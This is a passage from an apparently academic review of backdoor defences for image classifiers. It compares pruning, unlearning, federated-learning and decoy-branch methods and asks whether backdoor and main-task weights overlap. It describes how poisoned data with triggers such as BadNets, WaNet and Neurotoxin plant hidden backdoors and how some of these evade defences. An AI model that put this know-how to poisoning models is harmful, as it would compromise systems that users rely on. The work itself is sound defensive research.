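| IID | Lockdown | 90.1 | 7.1 | 83.7 |
| Non-IID | none | 88.8 | 86.4 | 13.0 |
| Non-IID | RLR | 72.9 | 29.5 | 51.4 |
| Non-IID | Lockdown | 86.1 | 3.4 | 82.2 |

Lockdown removes most of the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. The last column shows that the repaired models mostly recognise the object despite the trigger, which makes the result more convincing. The loss of clean accuracy grows from about one percentage point with IID data to 3.7 points with the most uneven data that Huang and colleagues tested. A weight useful to only a few honest clients can get as few votes as an attacker's weight, and then vote counts can't be used to tell the two apart.

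The defence works even when the masks barely change. By default, a client replaces at most 0.01% of each layer's weights in a round, and this rate declines to zero over the 200 rounds, so a client can replace only about 1% of a layer in total. With a rate ten times lower, the ASR was still only 5.2% for IID data and 8.5% for non-IID data. When Huang and colleagues froze the masks, so that every client trained the same quarter of the weights throughout, the ASR was 49.4% and 85.3%, respectively.

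All the masks start out the same, so clients differ in the vote only by the few weights they have replaced. So in these models, a small set of weights seems to be necessary for the backdoor but not for the main task, as set separation predicts. However, the comparison is less controlled than an ordinary pruning experiment, because changing the replacement rate also changes the training.

Comparing the model before and after consensus fusion is not a clean test either. The vote cut the ASR by up to 80 percentage points, but it also raised clean accuracy by up to 60 points. Accuracy probably rose because roughly three quarters of the weights, which no client trained, kept their random starting values until the vote set them to zero. Some of the fall in ASR could have the same cause.

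A single filter provides more concrete evidence. In a model with "horse" as the target label, Huang and colleagues noticed that filter 86 in the last convolutional layer was prominent in an attacker's part of the network but not in the part that an honest client used. Its strongest connection to the outputs was to "horse", and the vote removed the filter. They found it by inspecting one model after training, so it is more an illustration than a test, but it looks very much like a backdoor neuron.

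Lockdown fails when the attacker knows which parameters the benign clients share.

### Lockdown under stronger attacks

Xu and colleagues got much worse results when they tested Lockdown on CIFAR-10 with IID data. They used a larger network, ResNet-18, and made 4 of 20 clients malicious instead of 4 of 40. Without a defence, the ASR was above 99.9%.

| Attack | Lockdown's ASR, 30% of attackers' data poisoned | Lockdown's ASR, 50% of attackers' data poisoned |
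|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.71% | 46.99% |
| Trigger split among attackers | 95.59% | 29.80% |
| Attackers' updates scaled up | 75.22% | 10.12% |

Lockdown did worse against all three attacks when the attackers poisoned less of their data. Huang and colleagues saw the same trend in their non-IID experiments, where the ASR was 7.6% with 5% of the attackers' data poisoned and 3.3% with 80%, but their IID results showed no clear trend. They suggest that attackers with more poisoned data choose masks that differ more from honest clients' masks. An attacker whose data are mostly clean chooses mostly the same weights as honest clients, so its backdoor weights may survive the vote.

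Xu and colleagues' tests also bear on their claim about shared weights. If Lockdown had deleted parameters that both tasks needed, both clean accuracy and the ASR should have fallen. Instead, Lockdown preserved the main task and left the backdoor in place in two tests. In the first, which had 100 clients with 20 taking part in each round, clean accuracy was 84.14% with Lockdown and 84.91% without a defence, while the ASR with Lockdown was 99.99%. The second used CIFAR-100 with very uneven data and a BadNets attack. Lockdown had almost the same clean accuracy as MASA, which rejects clients' entire updates and prunes nothing, but it classified only 6.84% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.00% for MASA.

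Clean accuracy fell sharply, to 29.42%, under the Neurotoxin attack. Neurotoxin puts the backdoor into the weights that matter least to the average update, so these weights are unlikely to overlap heavily with those used for the main task.

Functional overlap could still explain why the backdoor survived. If the backdoor relied on weights that honest clients also needed, the vote would retain those weights and both tasks would keep working. But the same would happen if honest clients had never dropped the backdoor weights from their masks. The backdoor's frequent survival is a good reason to doubt Lockdown as a defence, but it doesn't show that the tasks share weights.

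### A decoy for the backdoor

A defender who controls centralised training can take a more direct approach and give the backdoor its own part of the network. Gu and colleagues imagined an attacker who adds a second network just to detect the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a defence by adding a small decoy branch that runs from the input image to the final classifier, alongside the main branch. The network is supposed to learn the backdoor in the decoy branch, which the defender removes after training.

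The idea relies on triggers being easier to learn than objects. When Zhu and colleagues trained both branches together, the decoy at first had a higher ASR and lower clean accuracy than the main branch. At the start of training, triggered images produced gradients of about equal size at the two branches' outputs. Within six passes through the data, the gradient at the decoy's output was more than 20 times larger for BadNets and more than 1,000 times larger for some other attacks. For clean images, the ratio between the two gradients stayed close to 1.

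This early difference doesn't last without further intervention. Their training method, Trapping and Removing (TR), combines the two branches' predictions for each image as

$$P(x)=w_oP_o(x)+w_hP_h(x),\qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o(x))}{E(P_o(x))+E(P_h(x))},\qquad w_h=1-w_o,$$

where $P_o$ is the main branch's prediction, $P_h$ is the decoy's, and $E$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is high when the branch is unsure. The less certain branch gets more weight. If the decoy has already learned some easy clean images, this gives the main branch a chance to learn them as well.

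After a first pass with only the classification loss, TR adds four terms that

- make the two branches' internal features for the same image dissimilar;
- make their predictions for the same image differ;
- push each branch's features away from the other branch's average features for that label in the previous pass; and
- keep the decoy's features close to its own averages from the previous pass.

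By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the decoy had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10% (chance level), while the main branch's ASR was close to zero. In tests of ten attacks on a ResNet-18, TR reduced the average ASR from 94.54% to 0.44% and clean accuracy from 94.50% to 93.44%. It needed no extra clean data or knowledge of which images carried the trigger.

The weights aren't completely separated, because both branches use the same final classifier. A low ASR also doesn't show that the main branch learned nothing about the trigger. Zhu and colleagues describe one triggered image that the main branch was almost certain belonged to a wrong class other than the target. The term that makes the branches' predictions differ rewards this kind of error, and it counts as a success for the defender under ASR. The share of triggered images classified correctly, which Huang and colleagues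 reported for Lockdown, would be a better test.

### Imposed separation and ordinary training

Lockdown and TR show that networks can learn the main task well while some of the weights needed for the backdoor can still be removed. So the two tasks don't have to depend on exactly the same weights. But both methods get this result by changing the training, and ordinary training has no term that rewards separation.

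Lockdown and TR each have a control run with less intervention. In Lockdown's, the masks were frozen, and one quarter of the weights was enough for both tasks, with 88.5% clean accuracy and an 85.3% ASR on non-IID data. TR's control run kept the decoy branch but omitted the four extra terms. After Zhu and colleagues removed the decoy from that network, the ASR of BadNets was still 99.91%, so the main branch had also learned the backdoor, even though it was easier to learn in the decoy.

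The TR control is evidence against a simple form of the independence argument. If independent tasks naturally settled in separate parts of a network, the decoy should have been enough. But the control doesn't show functional overlap, because the main branch may have had its own backdoor neurons, like those that Wu and Wang pruned from ordinary networks. Pruning the main branch after the control run would test this.

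Even with all four terms, separation can depend on the details of the decoy. For WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp, the standard decoy of two convolutional blocks brought the ASR down to 1.33%. The ASR stayed above 80% with one block, with three blocks, and with two blocks but without the part that directs attention to particular regions of the image. All four versions stopped BadNets completely, so a fixed patch is apparently easy to separate from the main task. Success against BadNets alone is therefore weak evidence that other backdoors can be separated too.

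This matters for Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that a network's starting point affects separation. In their plots of network features, poisoned images were mixed in with clean ones when the network was trained from scratch, but formed a relatively isolated group when it was pre-trained on ImageNet. The plots show activations reduced to two dimensions and don't identify which weights either task uses.

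Zhu and colleagues also found that the decoy's size hardly mattered when an attacker fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. The ASR was 2.69% with a decoy of one transformer block and about 0.1% with three or more. They attribute this to the natural separation between the old knowledge and the new backdoor. But they used the BadNets attack, for which the decoy's size hadn't mattered in networks trained from scratch either. Repeating the test with WaNet could show whether pre-training makes a difference.

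## Unlearning tests of whether the two tasks share neurons

In an unlearning test, researchers make a network forget one task and see what happens to the other. If the main task and the backdoor use separate neurons, making the network forget ordinary images should leave the backdoor neurons unchanged. Li and colleagues report roughly this result. Lin and colleagues, however, report that the neurons that change most when a network forgets ordinary images also tend to change most when it forgets triggered ones.

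### Forgetting and relearning ordinary images

On CIFAR-10, RNP uses 500 clean images and works in three stages:

1. Raise the network's loss on the clean images, letting every weight change, until clean accuracy falls to about 10%. Call the resulting weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Keep $\hat\theta$ fixed and give each filter a mask between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Adjust the masks to lower the loss on the same images:

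$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y)\big].$$

3. Go back to the original network and delete the filters whose masks ended below a threshold. The defender chooses the threshold by how much clean accuracy she is willing to lose, which was about two points in the main tests.

Li and colleagues explain that the first stage erases the main-task neurons and leaves the backdoor neurons mostly unchanged. In the second stage, they say, the network can't restore individual weights, so it repurposes the backdoor neurons to make up for the lost features, and the mask values of those neurons fall. Both stages seem to be necessary. Learning the masks without unlearning first left the ASR of BadNets at 100%, and the backdoor also survived when they let individual weights recover instead of whole filters.

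For a BadNets network, they deleted neurons in order of their masks, lowest first:

| Neurons deleted | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93.40 |
| 5 | 100 | 93.39 |
| 11 | 95.50 | 92.84 |
| 23 | 81 | 92.80 |
| 41 | 0.20 | 92.22 |
| 75 | 0 | 91.17 |
| 178 | 0 | 86.92 |

Deleting 41 neurons, less than 1% of the network, disabled the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Most of the drop in ASR came with the last 18 deletions, so the backdoor may have depended little on some of the first 23 neurons.

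RNP also worked against an attack that optimises triggered images so that their internal features collide with those of clean images. RNP deleted 155 neurons, which cut the ASR from 100% to 1.80% and clean accuracy from 94.67% to 90.93%. ANP deleted 199 neurons from the same network and left the ASR at 74.75%.

The effect of deletion on clean accuracy depended on the layer. When Li and colleagues restricted the masks to the first of ResNet-18's four blocks, RNP deleted 56 neurons and clean accuracy fell to 73.37%. When they restricted the masks to the last block, RNP deleted 55 neurons and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 93.61%. The ASR fell below 10% in both cases. The main task therefore depended on the neurons RNP deleted near the input, but not on those it deleted near the output.

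These results don't carry over to every network. When Lin and colleagues ran RNP on their own CIFAR-10 networks, the average ASR over eight attacks was 29%. They used only 250 clean images because RNP did badly with 2,500. In the original tests, too, more clean data sometimes made RNP delete main-task neurons. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the clean set grew to 5,000 images.

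### Neurons that change under both kinds of unlearning

Lin and colleagues measured the weights directly. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, with weights indexed by $i$, they define the neuron weight change (NWC) as

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k^{(l)} = \sum_i \big|\theta_{\text{ul},ki}^{(l)} - \theta_{\text{bd},ki}^{(l)}\big|,$$

where $\theta_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoored network's weights and $\theta_{\text{ul}}$ is its weights after unlearning. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. They did this for four attacks: BadNets, WaNet, and two that generate a different trigger for each image (Input-aware and SSBA). Starting from each backdoored network, they ran clean unlearning and poison unlearning separately and compared the NWCs in the last convolutional layer. The two were positively correlated for all four attacks.

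A neuron-level correlation doesn't mean the same weights changed. Suppose each neuron has two weights, and clean unlearning changes only the first while poison unlearning changes only the second. If both changes are large in the same neurons and small in the others, the NWCs can match perfectly even though no weight changes under both.

Lin and colleagues allow for something like this in their defence, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD). They run clean unlearning, then return to the original network and select the 15% of neurons with the highest NWC. They rank all the individual weights inside these neurons by how much each one changed and set the top 70% to zero, rather than deleting the neurons whole.

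They compared this choice with deleting whole neurons and with zeroing the top 70% of weights within each neuron separately. For each method, they selected more neurons until the ASR was at most 0.05%, then measured clean accuracy before any fine-tuning. LF in the table is an attack with a low-frequency trigger pattern.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before (%) | Whole neurons deleted (%) | Top 70% within each neuron (%) | Top 70% across neurons (%) |
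|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 | 69.53 | 68.20 | 80.94 |
| Blended | 93.47 | 76.13 | 64.20 | 82.72 |
| LF | 93.19 | 76.41 | 78.64 | 82.42 |
| SSBA | 92.88 | 74.55 | 75.43 | 83.10 |

Deleting whole neurons lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 22 points, so this ranking evidently selects neurons that the main task needs. Sparing some of their weights reduced the loss to 10 or 11 points, which would make sense if the two tasks partly used different weights inside the same neurons. But the three schemes may have deleted different numbers of weights, and a fair comparison would delete the same number in each.

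TSBD needs fine-tuning because of the remaining loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images brought accuracy back above 90%, but the ASR also rose, to 7.6% for SSBA. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients during unlearning than those in clean networks, so they added a penalty on gradient size. This kept the ASR below 3% for all four attacks. Across eight attacks, TSBD cut the average ASR from 97.29% to 2.18% and left clean accuracy at 91.70%, slightly above its starting point. As with fine-pruning, we can't tell from these final scores how much the two tasks overlapped. But the rise in ASR after ordinary fine-tuning suggests that part of the backdoor remained in weights TSBD hadn't zeroed.

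### A backdoor that grows stronger

The two papers disagree partly about what it means for a backdoor neuron to stay the same. Lin and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron fired before and after unlearning. Clean unlearning raised the neurons' responses to triggered images, and poison unlearning lowered them. Responses to clean images changed only slightly in both cases. So the same neurons changed a lot under both procedures, but NWC can't show that their responses to the trigger moved in opposite directions, because it adds up absolute values.

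This makes sense if clean unlearning uses the backdoor. The procedure trains the network to misclassify clean images, and a backdoored network already has a mechanism for giving a particular wrong answer. Strengthening that mechanism until it responds to clean images is an easy way to raise the loss.

The RNP experiments fit this account well. After clean unlearning, the networks tended to assign clean images to the attacker's target class, which let Li and colleagues identify the target label in every trial for all ten attacks they tested. They attribute this tendency to the gradual removal of the other classes' neurons, but a strengthened backdoor would have the same effect. Their main evidence that backdoor neurons survive unlearning is a set of feature maps in which the network still responds to a triggered image. This response shows that the backdoor still works, but it gives little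 information about how far the backdoor's weights have moved.

A strengthened backdoor would also explain why RNP's masks identify the backdoor filters. The masks start at 1 and can't go higher, so the recovery stage can only turn filters down. If the network is misclassifying clean images as the target class, the quickest way to restore accuracy is to turn down the filters responsible. This explanation doesn't require the network to repurpose them.

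One disagreement remains, over which neurons to delete. Li and colleagues state that, after unlearning alone, the neurons to delete are those that changed *least*. When they tried this on BadNets, the ASR fell to zero and clean accuracy was 40.5%. However, they appear to have pruned the unlearned network, whose accuracy was already near 10%, so the result doesn't measure how much accuracy the original network would lose. TSBD, by contrast, deletes the neurons that changed *most* and also brings the ASR to zero. The two groups unlearned with very different learning rates (0.01 and 0.0001) and amounts of data. Nobody seems to have compared the two deletions, at equal size, on the same original network, which would be an easy way to settle this part of the dispute.

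### Client models that forget faster

In federated learning, Xu and colleagues studied how quickly whole models forget. Their experiment had six clients, two of them malicious, and used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on CIFAR-100. The server ran five epochs of clean unlearning on each client's model, after which the malicious clients' models had higher loss than the other four. The two groups separated clearly on both datasets, and models within each group behaved alike.

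MASA, the defence they built on this, first mixes each client's update $\Delta_i$ with the average update $\bar\Delta$:

$$\tilde\theta_i = \theta^{t-1} + \lambda\Delta_i + (1-\lambda)\bar\Delta.$$

Here $\theta^{t-1}$ is the previous global model and $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1. The mixing reduces differences that come only from clients having different kinds of images. The server then unlearns each mixed model on a small clean dataset and adds up its loss along the way, giving a total $A_i$. It accepts the client's original update if

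$$\frac{A_i - \mathrm{median}(A)}{\sigma(A)} < \delta,$$

where $\sigma(A)$ is the standard deviation of the totals over all clients. The median keeps a few very high totals from shifting the baseline.

With 4 of 20 clients malicious and IID data, MASA held the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.88%, compared with 0.56% for an ideal server that knew which updates to reject. On CIFAR-10 data that varied between clients, with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\delta = 1$, the detection results were as follows:

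| Attack | Honest updates kept (%) | Malicious updates let through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.25 | 2.75 |
| Trigger split among attackers | 98.81 | 7.75 |
| Attackers limit the size of their weights | 97.56 | 10.00 |

Without the mixing step, the share of malicious updates that got through rose from 7% to 12.5% on average. MASA also needs enough clean images. With varied data, cutting the server's set from 500 images to 50 let the backdoor through completely.

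The difference in forgetting is real and useful. Xu and colleagues explain it by saying that backdoor parameters are less active on clean inputs, so unlearning mainly affects the main-task parameters and goes faster. But a model's total loss doesn't show which neurons changed, and a network that can misclassify everything by strengthening its backdoor should also forget faster than one without a backdoor. The server could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the malicious models' wrong answers are mostly the target label.

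The comparison also has a simpler confounder. By default, each malicious client poisons half of its data, so it has only half as many clean images for learning the main task and may learn it less well for that reason alone. An honest client with half the usual data would be a suitable control.

### Forgetting with random labels

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces SEAM, which removed most of the backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' tests of 12 defences. SEAM makes a backdoored network forget by training it on a few clean images, each given a random wrong label. With ten classes, this stage stops when accuracy on those images falls below 20%. SEAM then trains the network on correctly labelled clean images until accuracy is back to 97% of its original value, which restores the main task but little of the backdoor.

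In one experiment, they started with a VGG-16 that had 92% clean accuracy and a 99% ASR. They trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean images and varied how many had wrong labels, from 100 to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, both measures fell to almost zero, the ASR slightly faster than clean accuracy, even though none of the images contained the trigger.

Their theory uses the same linear approximation as Zhang and colleagues' theorem. If $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output on input $x$ with respect to the weights, then training on forgetting images $X$ changes the weights by

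$$\Delta\theta = \phi(X)^\top\big[\phi(X)\phi(X)^\top + \lambda I\big]^{-1} r,$$

where $r$ is the gap between the new labels and the network's current outputs, and $\lambda$ is now a small constant that stabilises the solution. Correct labels make $r$ small, because the network already gets most clean images right. Random wrong labels make it large. This would explain why two ordinary fine-tuning baselines did badly in their tests, even with the same clean data.

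In the formula, the weight change is a combination of the clean images' gradients. If the two tasks were fully separated by direction, the gradient of a triggered image $\tilde x$ would be perpendicular to all of these gradients, $\phi(\tilde x)\cdot\Delta\theta$ would be zero, and no choice of labels could make the network forget the backdoor. The network did forget it, so the gradients must overlap, at least to the extent that the approximation holds for such a large change. This agrees with the angles of less than 90 degrees that Zhang and colleagues measured.

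SEAM is also evidence against the idea that backdoor neurons are completely silent on clean images. If they were, clean data would leave them unchanged through both stages, and the backdoor should return with the main task.

But SEAM's success doesn't show that the two tasks share neurons throughout the network. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on TrojanNet, an attack that trains a separate small network to recognise the trigger and joins it to the main network just before the final layer, much like the two-network design that Gu and colleagues imagined. SEAM still cut TrojanNet's ASR from 100% to below 4% in all twelve networks tested, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. In a VGG16, they also found that training on random labels changed the layers near the output most and largely preserved the early ones. The forgetting may therefore happen where the trigger signal feeds into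 the class outputs, which both tasks have to use, and the trigger detector could survive without any connection to the target class.

### What separation and overlap predict

In the table, "separate neurons" means strict set separation, where clean images don't affect the backdoor neurons. "Shared neurons" means functional overlap in which the main task needs the neurons the backdoor uses.

| Test | Separate neurons predict | Shared neurons predict | Result |
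|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the filters RNP selects | only the ASR falls | both measures fall | only the ASR falls, at little cost in accuracy |
| Compare NWC under clean and poison unlearning | different neurons change | the same neurons change | the same neurons tend to change |
| Delete the neurons with the highest clean-unlearning NWC | only clean accuracy falls | both fall | both fall |
| Compare forgetting in honest and malicious models | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | malicious models forget faster |
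| Train on random labels, then on correct ones | the backdoor survives | both tasks fade, and the main task returns | both fade, and the main task returns |

RNP's deletions are stronger evidence for separation than the NWC and random-label results are for sharing. If the main task needs every neuron that the backdoor needs, it is hard to explain how RNP can delete backdoor neurons with little harm to the main task. The NWC and random-label results are easier to explain without sharing, because a backdoor neuron that fires weakly on clean images will get some gradient from them. Clean data can therefore change that neuron during training even if the main task would work just as well without it.

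This intermediate case explains most of the table. It doesn't fully explain the third row, where clean accuracy fell by up to 22 points, but a ranking that mixes a few backdoor neurons with many important main-task neurons would also produce that result.

### Shared function or general sensitivity

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that a large weight change identifies a neuron's function. It introduces OTBR, a defence that needs no clean data and instead makes the network unlearn random noise. The neurons that changed most under noise unlearning again tended to change most under poison unlearning. Random noise contains neither the main task's objects nor the trigger, so a shared task, in any ordinary sense, can't explain this correlation.

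Some neurons may simply change more than others whatever the network is unlearning, perhaps because they have large weights or strong connections to the output. A small model shows how far this could go. Suppose that neuron $k$'s change is $s_k a_k$ under clean unlearning and $s_k b_k$ under poison unlearning, where $s_k$ is its general sensitivity and $a_k$ and $b_k$ reflect its role in each task. If all three are independent, and $\log a$ and $\log b$ have the same variance, the correlation between the logarithms of the two changes is

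$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log s)+\mathrm{Var}(\log a)}.$$

If sensitivity accounts for 80% of the variance, the correlation is 0.8, even though a neuron's role in one task does not predict its role in the other.

Sensitivity can't be the full explanation, because the neurons with high NWC do seem to be related to the trigger. Lin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activation changed when the trigger appeared. The clean-unlearning NWC ranking matched this ranking better than those from fine-pruning, CLP, ANP or RNP did. Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks are unusually fragile to perturbations of their neurons, which suggests how the same neurons could be both sensitive and related to the trigger. Backdoor neurons might change under every kind of unlearning because they are sensitive, even if the main task doesn't depend on them at all.

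Noise isn't a perfectly neutral control either. It may partly activate the trigger detector, in which case noise unlearning would act directly on the backdoor.

### An ablation that could decide

To decide between shared function and sensitivity, an experimenter would have to delete the neurons in question and compare the damage with that from equally sensitive neurons. With the real trigger available, she could do it as follows:

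1. Run clean, poison and noise unlearning separately from the same backdoored network, and record each neuron's NWC.
2. Select the neurons that rank high under both clean and poison unlearning. Call this set $S$.
3. For each neuron in $S$, find one in the same layer with a similar weight norm and a similar NWC under noise unlearning, but a low NWC under poison unlearning. Call this set $R$.
4. Delete $S$ from one copy of the original network and $R$ from another, without fine-tuning.
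5. Measure the clean loss, clean accuracy and ASR of both copies, and the share of triggered images that each classifies correctly.

Deleting the neurons in $S$ should disable the backdoor. It should also raise the clean loss substantially if those neurons serve both tasks, but barely affect it if they are backdoor neurons that change easily. Deleting $R$ shows how much damage comes from removing any group of sensitive neurons. If deleting $S$ harms the main task, this comparison is needed because deleting $R$ might harm it just as much. Lin and colleagues came close to this experiment by deleting whole neurons, but they had no matched set for comparison.

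Deleting neurons can damage the main task enough to raise the clean loss without lowering accuracy, as in the earlier two-neuron example. If another neuron duplicates a deleted neuron's function, even the loss may not change, so the experimenter should also delete the neurons in $S$ in groups of different sizes.

If both tasks get worse, she should repeat the comparison with individual weights. If deleting only the weights that changed most under poison unlearning disables the backdoor and spares the main task, the tasks share neurons but use different weights within them. If every such deletion harms both tasks, she can still subtract a trigger vector from the same network to test whether the tasks have separate directions.

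## Conditions under which backdoor and main-task weights overlap

An attacker chooses the trigger, the poisoning rate and often the training settings, and any of these could affect how much the backdoor and the main task share weights. Most experiments that vary these choices examine the network's features, meaning the outputs of its last layer before the final classifier, so they give only indirect evidence about weights. Features are tangled when those of triggered images are close to those of ordinary images of the target class.

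### What features reveal about weights

Suppose a triggered image $B(x)$ and a clean image $x'$ of the target class have identical features, $\phi(B(x)) = \phi(x')$. The final classifier then assigns both images the same label, whatever its weights are. A defender who edits only the classifier can't remove the backdoor without changing the label of the clean image.

The backdoor and the main task may share a feature but still use separate weights in earlier layers. Let $c$ be 1 if an image shows the target class and 0 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An early layer adds the two signals into a single feature, $\phi = c + t$, and the classifier predicts the target class when $\phi$ is above 0.5. A clean image of the target class and a triggered image of another class both give $\phi = 1$, so $\phi$ does not distinguish between them. But cutting the connection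 from $t$ to $\phi$ removes the backdoor and leaves the main task unchanged.

Separate features don't guarantee separate weights either. In version B of the earlier two-weight classifier, the clean inputs had features $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the triggered input had $(1, -1)$. The triggered input is easy to tell apart from the clean ones, yet both tasks needed the first weight.

Entangled features therefore make the backdoor and main task depend on the same weights in later layers. Ablation experiments are needed to determine whether the two tasks also share weights in earlier layers.

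### Poisoning rate

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tests two simple repairs on ResNet-18 networks backdoored on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The repairs are ordinary fine-tuning on clean images and linear probing, which also uses clean images but updates only the final classifier.

Both repairs worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above, where linear probing cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Both mostly failed at lower rates. For a Blended attack, Min and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poisoning rate but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%.

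Linear probing failed at 1%, as expected if the features are tangled. It succeeded at 10%, even though the clean images never show the trigger. As with SEAM, clean data can weaken a backdoor only if the two tasks' directions overlap, so the tasks probably shared some feature directions even at 10%, where the clusters were separate.

If tangled features are the obstacle, a repair that changes them should work better. Min and colleagues first tried FE-tuning, in which they replaced the classifier with a random one, froze it and trained only the earlier layers on clean images. This forced the features to change. Averaged over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, FE-tuning reduced the ASR from 90% to 15%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

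Their full method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), also starts with a random classifier but trains the whole network:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(w^\top\phi(x;\theta),\,y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w,\, w_{\text{orig}}\rangle, \qquad \|w\| = \|w_{\text{orig}}\|.$$

Here $w$ is the new classifier's weights, $w_{\text{orig}}$ is the backdoored classifier's weights and $\theta$ is the weights of the earlier layers. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second pushes $w$ to point away from $w_{\text{orig}}$, so the features have to shift to keep clean images correctly classified. Fixing the size of $w$ stops training from lowering the second term indefinitely by making $w$ larger.

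The table shows the ASR at a 1% poisoning rate. The label-consistent attack adds triggers only to images that already belong to the target class.

| Attack | Before (%) | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | FE-tuning (%) | FST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| SSBA | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Label-consistent | 99.2 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 0.3 |

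FST lowered clean accuracy by less than two points in each case. Over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it cut the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. The main task evidently didn't need the tangled features, since a network with different features did almost as well. But FST changes every layer, so its success doesn't show whether the backdoor used separate weights from the main task.

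Min and colleagues also ran ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to perturbation, and those results are more directly relevant to weights. The next table shows how much clean accuracy dropped after ANP and the ASR that remained. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset and attack | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2.5 points lost, 0.5% ASR | 2.1 points, 0.8% | 10.0 points, 12.1% |
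| CIFAR-10, Blended | 3.2 points, 5.3% | 4.8 points, 1.2% | 3.5 points, 7.9% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 0.1 points, 0.0% | 0.0 points, 0.0% | 0.0 points, 0.0% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 1.6 points, 0.0% | 5.5 points, 41.0% | 7.5 points, 45.1% |

On CIFAR-10, pruning generally reduced clean accuracy more at lower poisoning rates. The average loss over five attacks was 1.7 points at 5% poisoning, 3.3 at 1% and 4.7 at 0.5%. (At 0.5%, a sixth attack, the label-consistent attack, still had an ASR of 98% after ANP.) We'd expect this pattern if lightly poisoned networks shared more neurons between the tasks, but also if their backdoor neurons were just harder to find, because ANP would then delete more main-task neurons by mistake.

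Deletions that barely reduce accuracy are easier to interpret. On traffic signs, ANP removed the BadNets backdoor at a 0.5% poisoning rate with almost no loss of accuracy, so a low poisoning rate doesn't by itself make the tasks depend on the same neurons. The Adaptive-Blend attack is an even clearer case. To tangle the features, it uses very few poisoned images, along with triggered images that keep their correct labels, and Min and colleagues' plot shows the features tightly mixed. On CIFAR-10, ANP still cut this attack's ASR from 83% to 4% and lowered clean accuracy by only two points, so the main task could do without at least some of the neurons that produced the tangled features. On traffic signs, ANP did worse against the same attack, leaving an ASR of 26% and lowering accuracy by nearly five points.

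The effect of the poisoning rate may also depend on the network's starting point. When Min and colleagues randomly re-initialized the classifier and then fine-tuned the whole network, the remaining BadNets ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 20% to 79% as the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.5%. In a pre-trained vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, it fell from 15% to almost zero over the same range. The dataset, the architecture and the amount of clean data also differed, so we can't attribute the reversal to pre-training alone. But it's a good reason not to assume that less poison always means more overlap. Zhang and colleagues also found that the poisoning rate hardly affected the angles between gradients, which doesn't support that assumption either.

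*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simple model trained with a squared loss, and measures how closely the model's weights align with a main-task direction and a trigger direction. At a fixed trigger strength, more poisoning weakens alignment with the main-task direction. More poisoning can also strengthen alignment with the trigger direction when the trigger is weak, and reduce it when the trigger is strong.

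*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a single neuron that learns its own features with a linear model. On synthetic data with 1% poisoning and the strongest trigger, the attack success rate was 70% for the neuron and 33% for the linear model, while clean accuracy was 93% for both. The neuron learned the backdoor much more easily, but neither measure shows how much the backdoor and main task overlap.

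### Training settings

Two networks with the same trigger can store their backdoors differently. In its original tests, fine-pruning completely removed a sunglasses-triggered backdoor from a face recogniser. Veldanda and Garg (2020) revisited this backdoor in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*. They varied the learning rate, batch size, starting weights, optimiser and image preprocessing, and found networks in which the backdoor neurons also fired on clean faces.

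Such neurons come late in fine-pruning's pruning order. In Veldanda and Garg's main comparison, fine-pruning lowered the ASR of a sunglasses backdoor only from 99.98% to 95.97%. They tested nine backdoored networks with different triggers and datasets, and fine-pruning brought the ASR below 20% in only one.

Veldanda and Garg's result is strong evidence against a general rule that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean inputs. It doesn't establish whether the main task needed the active ones, though a different pruning order might have. Veldanda and Garg were searching for settings that broke the defence, so we can't infer from their success how common such networks are. They also varied many settings, so we don't know which one mattered. Still, a result from one training run can't establish how a given attack generally divides its weights.

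### How similar the two tasks are

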